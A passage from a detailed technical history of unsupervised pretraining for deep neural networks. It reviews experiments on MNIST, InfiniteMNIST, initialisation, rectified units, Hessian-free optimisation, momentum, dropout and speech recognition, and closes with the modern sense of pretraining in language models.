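| Weight size | same as with random weights of the same sizes | same as with random weights of the same sizes |
| Optimisation | lower than without pretraining | lower, because the network fits better |
| Regularisation | no lower than without pretraining, perhaps higher | lower, even at an equal training error |

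More than one of these could be true at once. Regularisation is the least obvious, because pretraining adds no penalty to the loss. Erhan and colleagues therefore sketched how a starting point can act as one. Divide the space of possible weights into regions R_k, each containing all the starting points from which gradient descent reaches the same minimum. Such a region is a basin of attraction. If v_k is its volume and π_k is the chance that pretraining ends inside it, then pretraining amounts to a prior probability for the weights θ, with a matching penalty:

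P(θ) = π_k / v_k for θ in R_k

penalty = −log P(θ)

If two basins have equal volume and random starting weights land in each half the time, the penalty is 0.69 for both, leaving out the volume term they share. If pretraining lands in the first basin 99 times out of 100, the penalty falls to 0.01 there and rises to 4.6 in the second. Unlike weight decay, which pulls on the weights throughout training, this penalty is constant within a basin, so it has no influence once fine-tuning has begun. Erhan and colleagues offered the penalty only as an illustration, since nobody can calculate π_k or v_k for a real network.

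### Design

The networks had one to five hidden layers of equal size. Erhan and colleagues pretrained some with RBMs and others with denoising autoencoders, and trained the rest from random weights. On MNIST, they allowed 50 epochs of pretraining for each layer and 50 epochs of training with labels.

They chose hyperparameters from a grid by training each combination with ten seeds and comparing errors on validation data. They then took the best combination for each type and depth of network and trained up to 400 more networks with new seeds. The new seeds matter because the best result on a grid may be partly due to luck, which does not carry over to new runs.

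The grid favoured pretraining by giving it more settings to try. An ordinary network had 60 combinations, from three layer sizes, five learning rates and four strengths of weight decay. Denoising autoencoders also had five pretraining learning rates, four noise levels and a choice between tied and untied weights, for 2,400 combinations in the full grid. This imbalance probably did little harm with one hidden layer, since Bergstra and Bengio later found that far fewer than 60 random trials could tune such a network well. It could matter more for deep networks without pretraining, which are harder to train.

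### Results across random seeds

The study gives exact test errors for networks with one and two hidden layers. The ranges are standard deviations across seeds.

| Starting weights | One hidden layer, test error (%) | Two hidden layers, test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Small random weights | 1.81 ± 0.07 | 1.77 ± 0.10 |
| Random weights with the pretrained sizes | 1.94 ± 0.09 | 1.69 ± 0.11 |
| Pretrained weights | 1.41 ± 0.07 | 1.37 ± 0.09 |

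Pretraining lowered the error by 0.40 percentage points, or 40 test digits, at both depths. That difference is at least four standard deviations, so chance variation between seeds cannot explain it. It is much firmer evidence that pretraining helped on MNIST than any earlier comparison of single runs.

Changing only the random seed typically moved a score by 7 to 11 test digits, which puts some of those earlier comparisons in doubt. If two methods' scores each have a standard deviation of 9 digits, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of 9 × √2, or about 13 digits. Vincent and colleagues' denoising autoencoders had beaten ordinary autoencoders by 12 digits on standard MNIST. If those scores came from single runs with similar variation, new seeds could easily have reversed the order.

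Pretraining helped networks with one hidden layer as much as networks with two, although nobody thought networks with one hidden layer were especially hard to train. At these depths, pretraining must have done something other than make deep networks easier to train.

That difficulty appeared in larger networks. Without pretraining, the average error rose beyond two hidden layers, the scores varied much more, and more runs did very badly. Erhan and colleagues inferred that a deeper network is more likely to reach a poor minimum from random weights. With pretraining, the error fell steadily up to four layers and the scores varied about as much at each depth. Five-layer networks did worse than four-layer ones even with pretraining, but without it the group could not train them at all. That failure suggests a problem of optimisation, at least in the deepest networks, because a penalty that trades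 training fit for generalisation would not explain it.

The baseline was again rather weak. Simard and colleagues had reached 1.6% error with 800 hidden units, a size also on the 2010 grid. That is three standard deviations better than the 2010 average of 1.81%, so it was probably not due to a lucky seed. The 2010 study's 50 epochs of training may have been too few. Compared with the older baseline, pretraining would have reduced the error by about 0.2 percentage points instead of 0.4.

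### Weights of the right size but in the wrong places

To test whether the size of the weights explained the gain, Erhan and colleagues pretrained a network and made separate histograms of each layer's weights and biases. They then replaced every weight and bias with a random draw from these histograms and fine-tuned the network. The new weights had the same mix of large and small values as the pretrained ones, but no longer formed any pattern. For example, a pretrained hidden unit that responds to a pen stroke has large weights along the stroke, and the redrawing scatters them across the image.

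With one hidden layer, the redrawn weights gave a worse result than small random ones. With two, they recovered 0.08 of the 0.40 points, which Erhan and colleagues judged not significant. The benefit therefore depended mainly on how the weights related to one another. Erhan and colleagues also noted that pretraining produces an unusual number of very large weights, and that drawing these independently might itself be harmful. The experiment rules out only one way of choosing the scale of random weights. In *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Deep Feedforward Neural Networks*, published the same year, Xavier Glorot and Bengio traced part of that difficulty to the combination of sigmoid units and standard random weights.

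### Training error and layer size

To compare optimisation with regularisation, Erhan and colleagues followed 400 networks with pretraining and 400 without, at each of three depths. After every epoch they recorded the cross-entropy loss on the training and test digits. This loss keeps changing even after a network has classified every training digit correctly.

With two or three hidden layers, pretraining did not generally lower the training loss. But whenever a pretrained network and an ordinary one had the same training loss, the pretrained one had the lower test loss. This is what the regularisation view predicts. With one hidden layer, however, pretraining did lower the training loss, as the optimisation view predicts. Erhan and colleagues admitted that their main hypothesis did not account for this. They suggested that each pretrained layer may lose some information about the digit's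 identity, so that a deeper stack makes the training labels harder to fit.

Another experiment compared pretraining only the bottom layer, the bottom two layers, or all three layers of a network. Pretraining more layers raised the final training loss on MNIST but improved the test results.

The group also tested the effect of layer size, training networks with 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 units per layer. If pretraining acts as a restriction, it should help a large network, which can fit the training set in many ways, but may harm a small one that already has too little freedom. Pretraining with either RBMs or denoising autoencoders helped the large networks at every depth but made the smallest ones worse. It's hard to see why a method that only improved optimisation would do this. Erhan and colleagues suggested that a small layer has room for only the most prominent variations among the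 images, and that these may be of little use for identifying the digit.

Conventional regularisers that penalise the squares or absolute values of the weights helped slightly on MNIST, but much less than pretraining did. If pretraining is a regulariser, its benefit comes from what the network learns about the images, not from keeping the weights small.

The training loss is imperfect evidence, though, because a large top layer can hide poor optimisation in the layers below. Bengio and colleagues had limited the top layer to 20 units in 2007 to avoid this.

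### How early stopping affected the 2007 result

The higher training error without pretraining in that 2007 experiment was the main evidence from MNIST classifiers that pretraining helped optimisation. But Bengio and colleagues had used early stopping, which ends training when the validation error stops improving. Early stopping is a sensible way to get a good test score, but it prevents a fair comparison of training errors. A network may begin to overfit long before it reaches a minimum of the training loss, so its final training error depends on when training stopped as well as on how low the error could have gone.

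Erhan and colleagues repeated the experiment and let training continue. The pretrained networks now had a higher training loss than the others, reversing the earlier result, but their test loss was still lower. Bengio was an author of both studies, so the correction came from the same group. The 2007 difference in training error was real, but it did not show that pretraining led to a lower minimum.

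Hinton and Salakhutdinov's deep autoencoders, however, had needed pretraining to learn at all well, and Erhan and colleagues accepted this as a strong sign of an optimisation effect. They suspected that the narrow code in the middle made these autoencoders differ from classifiers, but left the question for later work.

### Training on endless digits

A conventional regulariser matters less as the training set grows, because the data themselves rule out more of the bad solutions. Erhan and colleagues used InfiniteMNIST, a program that Gaëlle Loosli and Léon Bottou wrote in 2007, to test whether the same was true of pretraining. According to the program's web page, *Formerly known as MNIST8M*, it makes each new image by shifting and deforming one of the 60,000 MNIST training digits. It can produce about a trillion different images.

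Networks without pretraining learned from 10 million labelled images. Pretrained networks received 2.5 million updates without labels and then 7.5 million with labels, so the total was the same. The score was the online error, measured on the next images in the stream before the network learned from them. Every image was new, so a network could not lower this error by memorising earlier ones. Each learning step also followed, on average, the gradient of the error on new images from the stream. The distinction between fitting the training data and generalising therefore almost disappeared.

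The advantage of pretraining persisted, and if anything increased, as the number of images grew. Without pretraining, networks with three hidden layers did worse than those with one, even with this much data. Among the three-layer networks, those pretrained with denoising autoencoders did better than those pretrained with RBMs.

The group then tested two networks with one hidden layer, one pretrained with RBMs and one not, again on all 10 million images in the stream. The pretrained network had the lower error throughout. Much of the support for the regularisation view had come from ordinary MNIST, where pretrained deep networks generalised better without fitting the training set better. Here pretraining improved the fit to the training set itself, as an optimisation effect would. The best strength for conventional weight penalties on InfiniteMNIST was zero, so these penalties did become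 useless, as expected.

Erhan and colleagues still favoured regularisation in their abstract, but in their discussion they called the conflict "on the surface, unresolved". In the conference paper, Erhan, Courville and colleagues wrote that results with very large amounts of data required a more nuanced view of the two effects.

### Why the starting point might matter for so long

The study proposed that the start of training has a lasting influence. The weights are small at first, so a modest change can move the network from one basin of attraction to another. As the weights grow, the network becomes more strongly nonlinear and escaping from a basin becomes harder. Pretraining would then place the network in a good basin before supervised training begins, and more labelled data would not move it out.

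Several observations fit this account. The group compared networks by their outputs for all the test digits rather than by their weights, because reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights but not what it computes. They used two standard methods to plot each network's outputs as a point on a flat map, and did this throughout training for 50 networks with pretraining and 50 without. The networks with and without pretraining began in different regions and stayed there, and the pretrained networks' region was much smaller. After about seven epochs, the paths of individual networks separated and did not come together again. A flat map can distort distances, so the picture supports the idea of separate basins but does not prove it.

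On InfiniteMNIST, the first-layer weight patterns of a DBN also looked almost the same after 7.5 million labelled updates as they had before. The third layer changed more.

The group also measured the influence of early examples. They divided 10 million InfiniteMNIST images into ten parts. For each part, they trained ten networks with one hidden layer, each with a different random sample in place of that part, and measured how much the networks' outputs differed on a fixed set of images. Replacing the first part changed the outputs more than replacing most later ones. The last part also had a strong influence, because a constant learning rate gives extra weight to the most recent images. Pretrained networks varied less, as expected if pretraining acts as a regulariser.

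Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, later proposed another kind of optimisation effect, in which pretraining makes learning faster without leading to a lower minimum. They studied networks without the curve σ, which can represent only linear functions but can be analysed exactly. Let u be the strength with which such a network connects one pattern in the images to the correct outputs, and let s be the strength it should learn. With one hidden layer, suitably normalised inputs and balanced starting weights, u grows at the rate

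du/dt = 2u(s − u) / τ

where τ is one over the learning rate. Growth is slow while u is small. If s is 1, u takes about 5.8τ to rise from 0.001 to 0.99, but only 2.3τ to get there from 0.5. In deeper networks the slow beginning lasts even longer. Pretraining can avoid it by starting u at a much higher value.

This works only if the directions in which the images vary most are also the ones that matter for the labels. Saxe and colleagues found that MNIST approximately meets this condition. A five-layer linear network learned MNIST faster with pretraining, even counting the time that pretraining took. Linear networks have no poor local minima, so pretraining's only advantage was speed. Saxe and colleagues did not expect the theory to carry over completely to networks with sigmoid units. But they reviewed experiments on nonlinear networks and found the same pattern, with good optimisation methods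 eventually reaching an equal training loss without pretraining.

Faster learning could account for some of the conflicting results. A network that learns faster will have a lower training error if training stops early, as it did in 2007, or after a fixed number of updates, as it did on InfiniteMNIST. That advantage may disappear if training continues until the loss stops falling. Ten million updates are too few to tell whether the networks without pretraining would eventually have caught up. Faster learning does not explain why pretrained networks did better on MNIST at the same training loss, so that result is still evidence for regularisation.

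### How far the results apply

The study was unusually careful about random seeds on MNIST, but its InfiniteMNIST runs used only one seed, chosen arbitrarily. This is a particular problem for the three-layer network without pretraining, because the results of such networks had varied greatly between seeds on MNIST. Bad luck could partly explain why it did worse than a network with a single hidden layer, and why RBMs did worse than denoising autoencoders.

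The 10 million images in InfiniteMNIST were also made from only 60,000 digits, so each original appeared in about 167 versions, and none came from a new writer. The online error therefore measured how well a network classified new deformations of familiar digits, which is easier than classifying unfamiliar handwriting. The experiment couldn't show whether pretraining would keep its advantage with millions of digits from different people.

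The only other dataset, Shapeset, consists of artificial 10-by-10-pixel images of triangles and squares, which the networks only had to tell apart. All the networks used sigmoid units and fully connected layers. Erhan and colleagues used months of computing time on a cluster, far more than most earlier studies. They chose simple data so that they could control the experiments, and acknowledged that other data might lead to different conclusions.

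*An Analysis of Unsupervised Pre-training in Light of Recent Advances* (2014) tested pretraining on convolutional networks with newer training methods, and found that it improved test scores in some conditions and worsened them in others. Bengio, Courville and Vincent, who had all worked on the 2010 study, had reconsidered the role of data in their 2012 review, *Representation Learning*. They still thought the regularisation effect was clear and the optimisation effect harder to isolate. But they reported that pretraining brought little or no benefit to networks with suitable units and starting weights, given plenty of labelled data and enough training time. They took this as a sign that pretraining acts as a prior, which a network may need less when it has many labels. In the 2010 study, however, the advantage of pretraining on InfiniteMNIST had lasted through millions of labelled images.

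## Training deep networks without pretraining, 2010 to 2013

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), working in Lugano, Switzerland, wanted to know whether plain networks really failed when they were deep, or just needed more training than anyone had given them. They trained deep, fully connected networks on MNIST with ordinary backpropagation, starting from random weights. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, they reported a test error of 0.35%, the lowest published on the dataset at the time.

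### Large networks and distorted digits

The group trained five networks with two to nine hidden layers. At the start of every epoch, they applied new distortions to all 60,000 training images. They rotated or slanted each digit by up to 15 degrees (7.5 for 1s and 7s, which look alike), changed its width and height by up to 15 or 20%, and added elastic distortions like those of Simard and colleagues. The networks therefore rarely processed the same image twice.

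| Hidden layers | Weights (millions) | Training time (hours) | Test error (%) | Lowest test error during training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 / 500 | 1.34 | 23.4 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| 1,500 / 1,000 / 500 | 3.26 | 44.2 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| 2,000 / 1,500 / 1,000 / 500 | 6.69 | 66.7 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| 2,500 / 2,000 / 1,500 / 1,000 / 500 | 12.11 | 114.5 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| nine layers of 1,000 | 8.86 | 107.7 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

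A graphics card, which does the same calculation on many numbers at once, ran backpropagation about 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor. Training the largest network took five days with the card and would have taken about six months without it.

Cireşan and colleagues chose when to stop training without using the test digits. The networks trained on distorted copies of the 60,000 training digits, so the group used the undistorted originals as a validation set and reported each network's test error at the point where its validation error was lowest. The originals are not independent of the training data, so they are a weaker check on overfitting than digits from new writers would be. The last column of the table gives the lowest test error each network reached during training. The group mentioned the 0.32% in that column but gave 0.35% as their result. They did not publish the validation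 errors, so readers cannot check whether the fourth network, which had the lowest test error of the five, also had the lowest validation error.

Cireşan and colleagues called their 0.35% error rate on MNIST "significantly better" than the 0.39% of Ranzato and colleagues. The difference is four of the 10,000 test digits, and the 95% interval for such a score is about 12 digits either way.

This result does not directly refute the case for pretraining based on the DBN's 1.25% error, because the DBN's task was permutation-invariant MNIST. That task rules out distorted images, since making them requires knowledge of geometry. The closest comparison is with Simard and colleagues' network of 800 hidden units, which had an error of 0.7% with elastic distortions. Cireşan and colleagues halved that error with more layers, more units and far more training. They did not report training their networks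 on the original images alone, or pretraining one before fine-tuning it on distorted images, so their experiment does not measure what pretraining would have added.

This result refutes the belief that backpropagation could not train a deep, fully connected network from random weights. It is less clear whether depth itself helped, because the deeper networks in the table mostly had more weights too, and a network with nine layers of 1,000 units did worse than a five-layer network with more weights.

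Erhan and colleagues had reached a different result in an experiment with 10 million distorted digits, where networks with three hidden layers and no pretraining did worse than networks with one. The Lugano group used many more images. They counted more than 10^15 weight updates per network, which means over 80 million images for the largest one. They also reduced the learning rate after every epoch and replaced the sigmoid σ with a scaled tanh, which has the same S shape but is centred on zero.

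### The size of the starting weights

The choice between sigmoid and tanh units mattered a good deal. In *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Deep Feedforward Neural Networks*, Glorot and Bengio recorded the activations and gradients in every layer during training, and found problems with both the sigmoid unit and the usual random starting weights.

At the start of training, the top hidden layer of a random network contains little that helps to identify the image. Glorot and Bengio suggested that the output layer therefore learns to rely on its biases, and that backpropagation pushes the top hidden layer's values towards 0, where they don't affect the output. A sigmoid unit gives 0 only at the flat end of its curve, where almost no gradient passes to the layers below. In a network with four hidden layers, the top layer stayed stuck there until about the hundredth epoch, and with five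 it never recovered. This may be why Erhan and colleagues had been unable to train five-layer sigmoid networks without pretraining. Sigmoid networks pretrained with RBMs did not have this problem. A tanh unit gives 0 at the steepest part of its curve, so pushing its values towards 0 does not block the gradient.

The second problem is the scale of the random weights, and Glorot and Bengio derived a better scale from two requirements. Suppose a layer has n_in inputs z_i with mean zero and variance Var(z), and its weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance Var(w). A unit's sum s = Σ_i w_i z_i then has the variance

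Var(s) = n_in Var(w) Var(z)

Near zero, tanh(s) is almost equal to s, so each layer multiplies the variance of its inputs by n_in Var(w). The signal keeps its strength on the way up if

n_in Var(w) = 1

On the way down, the derivative for each unit is a sum over the n_out units in the layer above. By the same argument, each layer multiplies the variance of the derivatives by n_out Var(w), and they keep their strength if

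n_out Var(w) = 1

Both conditions can hold only if the layers have the same size. As a compromise, Glorot and Bengio used the average of the two sizes:

Var(w) = 2 / (n_in + n_out)

Numbers drawn evenly from between −a and a have variance a²/3, so the weights should come from the range

−√(6 / (n_in + n_out)) to +√(6 / (n_in + n_out))

The usual rule drew initial weights uniformly between −1/√n_in and 1/√n_in, which gives a variance of 1/(3n_in). Each layer then cuts the variance of the signal to a third. After five layers the variance has fallen to 1/243, and a typical signal is about 16 times weaker. For layers of 1,000 units, the new rule only raises the limit from 0.032 to 0.055, but the effect multiplies with each layer.

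The derivation also shows that, under the old rule, the weight gradients start training at about the same size in every layer. The gradient for a weight is the value of the unit below it times the derivative for the unit above it. The values shrink on the way up and the derivatives shrink on the way down, so their product stays about the same. Adding layers makes all the gradients smaller. This contradicts the common account that the lowest layers learn slowly because their gradients are the weakest.

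Glorot and Bengio tested networks with five hidden layers on MNIST and on a set of artificial images. Each artificial image contained one shape or two overlapping shapes, which the network had to identify.

| Units | Starting weights | MNIST, test error (%) | Shapes, test error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | old rule | 2.21 | 82.61 |
| Tanh | old rule | 1.76 | 27.15 |
| Tanh | new rule | 1.64 | 15.60 |

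On the shapes, the new weights removed over 40% of the errors made by tanh networks. On MNIST they prevented only 12 errors, about the difference that changing the random seed could make, so someone working only with MNIST could easily have missed the improvement. The MNIST error was still well above the 1.2 to 1.4% that pretrained networks usually reached. Glorot and Bengio concluded that keeping signals and gradients at a steady strength removed "a good part" of the gap between networks trained with and without pretraining.

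### Rectified linear units

Even at its steepest point, σ has a slope of only 1/4. Leaving the weights aside, five layers of sigmoid units therefore shrink a derivative by a factor of at least 4^5, or about 1,000. A rectified linear unit uses a simpler function:

r(t) = max(0, t)

When the weighted sum of a rectified linear unit's inputs is positive, its slope is 1 and the derivative passes back through it unchanged. When the sum is negative, the unit outputs exactly 0 and passes no derivative back. With random starting weights, about half the units output 0 for any given image.

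Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, considered whether rectified units might block learning because their slope is zero for negative inputs. They compared these units with softplus, log(1 + e^t), a smooth curve of similar shape whose slope is never zero. Without pretraining, softplus did worse on all four of their image datasets. They suggested that a blocked path does little harm as long as the gradient can reach the lower layers through other units.

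They then trained networks with and without pretraining. The pretraining used denoising autoencoders, which were trained to fill in a quarter of the pixels. The networks had three hidden layers of 1,000 units, except those for NORB, a set of toy photographs, which had two larger layers. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs, and NISTP consists of distorted characters in 62 classes.

| Dataset | Labelled training examples | Rectified, pretrained (%) | Rectified, not pretrained (%) | Tanh, pretrained (%) | Tanh, not pretrained (%) |
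|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50,000 | 1.20 | 1.43 | 1.16 | 1.57 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 49.96 | 50.86 | 50.79 | 52.62 |
| NISTP | 81,920,000 | 32.86 | 32.64 | 35.89 | 36.46 |
| NORB | 233,172 | 16.46 | 16.40 | 17.66 | 19.29 |

Glorot and colleagues concluded that pretraining brought "almost no improvement" to networks of rectified units. That is a fair description of the results on NISTP and NORB, the two larger datasets. On MNIST, pretraining still prevented 23 of the rectified network's 143 errors, down from 41 with tanh units, and the best score came from a pretrained tanh network.

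On NORB, the group also varied the amount of labelled data, pretraining networks on all the images and then fine-tuning them with labels for some or all. Pretraining helped rectified networks a great deal when there were few labels, but the benefit shrank as the group added labels and disappeared when every image had one. Tanh networks benefited from pretraining however many labels were used.

A test on restaurant reviews gave a similar result for text. The task was to predict a reviewer's rating from one to five stars, using 10,000 labelled reviews and 300,000 unlabelled ones. A pretrained network with three hidden layers had a root mean squared error of 0.746 stars, while the group could not get below 0.833 without pretraining. *An Analysis of Unsupervised Pre-training in Light of Recent Advances* later reported the same dependence for convolutional networks, where pretraining improved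 accuracy when unlabelled images greatly outnumbered labelled ones and reduced it when they did not.

Vinod Nair and Hinton had reached a different conclusion in 2010. They also used rectified units on NORB, and found that pretraining with RBMs lowered the error from 17.6% to below 16%. Glorot and colleagues thought the results were compatible, since their own experiments used autoencoders and several other datasets. But without pretraining, their network had an error of 16.40%, lower than that of Nair and Hinton's network without pretraining, so a weak baseline may account for much of the benefit in the earlier study.

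### Stronger optimisation

Hinton and Salakhutdinov's deep autoencoders had been the best evidence that some networks could not learn without pretraining. In *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization* (2010), Martens trained the same autoencoders from random weights and reached lower training errors than the pretrained originals.

He argued that gradient descent had been slowed by a long, narrow valley in the loss, steep across and nearly flat along the bottom, rather than stuck in local minima. The loss 50x² + 0.5y², for example, has curvature 100 in the x direction and 1 in the y direction. With learning rate ε, each step multiplies x by 1 − 100ε and y by 1 − ε. If ε is greater than 0.02, x moves farther from the minimum at every step. If ε is 0.01, x reaches its minimum in one step, but y needs about 460 steps to fall to 1% of its starting value. In a large network, such slow progress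 can look like a local minimum.

Newton's method avoids this by dividing the slope in each direction by the curvature, which solves the example in one step. For a network, however, it needs the Hessian H, a table with the curvature for every pair of weights. The MNIST autoencoder has about 2.8 million weights, so its Hessian has about 8 trillion entries. Martens's method does without the table. It needs only the product of H with a direction d, which one can estimate from two ordinary gradients of the loss E, using a small number δ:

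Hd ≈ [∇E(w + δd) − ∇E(w)] / δ

Conjugate gradient, a standard algorithm, uses many such products to choose each step. Martens computed the products exactly instead of using this estimate, and replaced H with a closely related matrix whose curvatures are never negative. His training runs rarely needed more than 200 of these large steps.

For comparison, he reran the 2006 method for longer than Hinton and Salakhutdinov had, which improved its results. The table gives the average squared reconstruction error on MNIST.

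| Method | Training error | Test error | Training error with weight decay | Test error with weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 2006 fine-tuning | 2.31 | 2.72 | 2.07 | 2.61 |
| Random weights, Hessian-free | 1.64 | 2.78 | 1.75 | 2.55 |
| Pretraining, Hessian-free | 1.63 | 2.46 | 1.60 | 2.28 |

With Hessian-free training and no weight decay, pretraining made almost no difference to the training error on MNIST but still lowered the test error by about 0.3, so its remaining benefit was mostly regularisation. The MNIST training errors are not final, because Martens stopped early to avoid overfitting. He did not need to stop early on the dataset of artificial curves, and pretraining made almost no difference to the training error there either. That error was 0.74 with the 2006 method, 0.11 with Hessian-free training from random weights, and 0.10 with Hessian-free training after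 pretraining.

A much simpler change to gradient descent turned out to be nearly as good. Sutskever, Martens and colleagues (2013), in *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning*, used momentum, which gives the weights a velocity v:

v ← μv − ε∇E(w)

w ← w + v

If the slope in some direction stays the same, the velocity builds up until each step is 1/(1 − μ) times as long as it would be without momentum, or 100 times as long for μ = 0.99. In a steep direction, the gradient keeps changing sign and the steps largely cancel. Momentum therefore speeds up movement along the bottom of the valley without having to compute any curvatures. The group's best results mostly came from Yurii Nesterov's variant, which computes the gradient at w + μv, the point the current velocity is about to move the weights to. This corrects a bad velocity sooner.

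On the MNIST autoencoder, the training error was 2.1 without momentum, 1.0 with μ limited to 0.9, and 0.73 with a limit of 0.99. An improved Hessian-free method reached 0.69. Training also depended on the size of the starting weights. Martens had given each unit only 15 nonzero incoming weights, large enough to make the units differ from one another without saturating them. When Sutskever and colleagues halved these weights, the training error on the curves rose from 0.074 to 16, while doubling them had little effect. They concluded that earlier attempts to train deep networks from random weights had probably failed because of poor starting weights.

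In 2011 Olivier Chapelle and Erhan, the lead author of the 2010 pretraining study, had already beaten the 2006 autoencoder results using gradient descent from Glorot and Bengio's starting weights, without pretraining. All these autoencoder experiments concern reconstruction. Sutskever and colleagues also reported only training errors, so their results settle whether optimisation required pretraining but not whether pretraining still helped on new images.

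### Dropout

The comparison on permutation-invariant MNIST, where the argument for pretraining had started, used a new regulariser called dropout. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) switched off each hidden unit with probability 0.5 every time the network processed a training image. Because the other units that could compensate for a unit's errors might be switched off, each unit had to learn something useful in many combinations. For testing, they kept all the units and halved their outgoing weights, because twice as many units were now active. This approximates averaging over the enormous number of smaller networks that dropout creates during training.

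The networks without pretraining had two or three hidden layers of 800 to 2,000 units each. Training lasted 3,000 epochs, compared with 50 in Erhan and colleagues' study. The learning rate started very large and fell by 0.2% per epoch. A cap on each unit's incoming weights kept them from growing out of control. Dropout in the hidden layers gave about 130 errors on the test set, and removing a random 20% of the pixels as well reduced this to about 110.

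The group also used dropout when fine-tuning two kinds of pretrained network, a DBN that Hinton's group had made public and a deep Boltzmann machine. The deep Boltzmann machine is a related model whose connections run both ways between all its layers. Its figures in the table are averages over five pretraining runs.

| Starting weights | Errors without dropout | Errors with dropout |
|---|---|---|
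| Random | 160 | about 110 |
| Pretrained DBN | 118 | 92 |
| Pretrained deep Boltzmann machine | 95 | 79 |

A network with random starting weights and no knowledge of images had now reached an error rate of about 1.1%, better than the 2006 DBN's 1.25%. Cireşan and colleagues' result could not provide this comparison. Pretraining still helped, and the pretrained network's average of 79 errors was a record for the permutation-invariant task. The DBN's advantage over random starting weights fell from 42 errors without dropout to about 18 with it. Some reduction is to be expected if dropout and pretraining both mainly prevent overfitting, though the networks in the table also differ in size and shape.

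The benefit of dropout alone is harder to measure from these figures, because the 160 errors are the best earlier published result for a plain network, not the score of the same networks trained for 3,000 epochs without dropout. Hinton and colleagues noted that the large, shrinking learning rate also gave a significant boost. The comparison is closer for the pretrained networks, because the networks in both columns start from the same weights.

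*Improving neural networks* plots test errors for several network shapes, and *Piecewise Linear Multilayer Perceptrons and Dropout* (2013) pointed out that it was unclear how the group had arrived at the figure of 110 errors. The 2013 paper described a more explicit procedure, which used 10,000 training digits as a validation set to decide when to stop, then continued training on all 60,000. Its network computed 1,200 sums in each of two hidden layers and passed on only the largest in each group of five. With dropout and no pretraining, it made 94 errors, two more than the pretrained DBN with dropout. *Maxout Networks* (2013) used similar units in a convolutional network with dropout and reported a test error of 0.45% on ordinary MNIST, without distorted training images.

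By early 2013, networks no longer needed pretraining to score well on permutation-invariant MNIST, but the lowest published error still came from a pretrained network.

### Speech recognition

Speech recognition was the most important test of pretraining outside vision. Recognisers of the time handled differences in timing with a hidden Markov model, which treats each speech sound as a short sequence of states. An acoustic model estimated how well each brief slice of the recording fitted each state. For decades the usual acoustic model had been a mixture of Gaussians, a sum of bell curves fitted to the measurements.

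A deep network could replace the acoustic model without changes to the rest of the system. Systems for TIMIT, which contains recordings of 630 American speakers, typically used 61 speech sounds with three states each, so the network had 183 output units. Its input was a window of neighbouring slices of audio. Researchers pretrained the hidden layers as a stack of RBMs on the sound measurements alone, then fine-tuned the network with backpropagation to identify the state.

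Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury (2013), in *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition*, trace the approach to a TIMIT experiment presented at a workshop in 2009, with networks of up to eight hidden layers. The result was only slightly better than that of the best existing single system, but the two systems made very different errors, which encouraged further work. Mohamed, Hinton and Penn (2012), in *Understanding How Deep Belief Networks Perform Acoustic Modelling*, later attributed the success of these networks on TIMIT to backpropagation, many hidden layers and generative pretraining. According to a University of Edinburgh lecture, *Neural Networks for Acoustic Modelling part 2*, pretraining always lowered the error rate in the TIMIT experiments.

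The approach also worked on everyday speech. Dahl, Yu and colleagues (2011) tested it on spoken queries to Bing's mobile search, with output units for states that also depend on the neighbouring sounds. Their system got 5.8 percentage points more sentences completely right than the stronger of two Gaussian mixture systems, or 16% fewer sentences with errors. This comparison tests the whole system, so measuring the contribution of pretraining would require comparing it with an equally deep network trained from random weights.

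Research groups at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM set out their shared views in Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*. A year later, Deng and colleagues, from three of those groups, wrote that pretraining had triggered the breakthrough in acoustic modelling but was unnecessary with a very large amount of labelled speech. With that much data, they reported, it mainly gave the starting weights about the right scale, which could be done in simpler ways. Their overview gives no error rates for the comparison, so it does not show how quickly the benefit fell as the labelled data grew.

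This explanation differs from Erhan and colleagues' finding on MNIST that the pattern of the pretrained weights mattered more than their scale. Both could be right. With 50,000 labelled digits, a pretrained pattern can supply information that the labels do not. A network with enough labelled speech can learn the pattern during fine-tuning, so it needs only initial weights from which backpropagation works.

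### Later judgements and language models

Deng and colleagues acknowledged how little anyone had known when the speech systems first succeeded. Training was so slow, even on graphics cards, that researchers could not test which parts of the method mattered, and the original design rested on "a lot of intuitive guesses". Researchers had first wanted to find any way of training a deep network that beat Gaussian mixtures and shallow networks. They later found that autoencoders and other methods could replace RBMs, that rectified units learned much faster than sigmoid units, and that dropout controlled the overfitting that came with rectified units.

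In 2013, Saxe and colleagues reviewed published experiments and reached a conclusion more favourable to pretraining. They agreed that the best results no longer required it, but argued that it still sped up learning and improved test scores when combined with the newer techniques. The MNIST results with dropout and Martens's results with autoencoders support the claim about test scores.

In his Nobel lecture in December 2024, Hinton compared RBMs to enzymes. In his account, RBMs had helped researchers go from believing that deep networks would never work to seeing that they could, and after that nobody needed RBMs.

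The word "pretraining" is now most familiar from language models, and *On the Provable Advantage of Unsupervised Pretraining* (2023) calls unsupervised pretraining a critical component of modern large-scale systems. The procedure has since changed. A typical language model learns to predict the next word or piece of a word from the text before it, whereas an RBM models the distribution of its inputs and an autoencoder reconstructs them. Backpropagation also trains all of the language model's layers together from random weights, which layer-by-layer pretraining was meant to avoid. The model learns from trillions of words and word pieces, far more than any later fine-tuning uses.

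The standard MNIST experiments had no such surplus, because pretraining used the same images as fine-tuning, 60,000 at most. *On the Provable Advantage* analyses why this matters. Suppose there are m unlabelled examples and n labelled ones. The error bound for learning from labels alone is proportional to

√(C / n)

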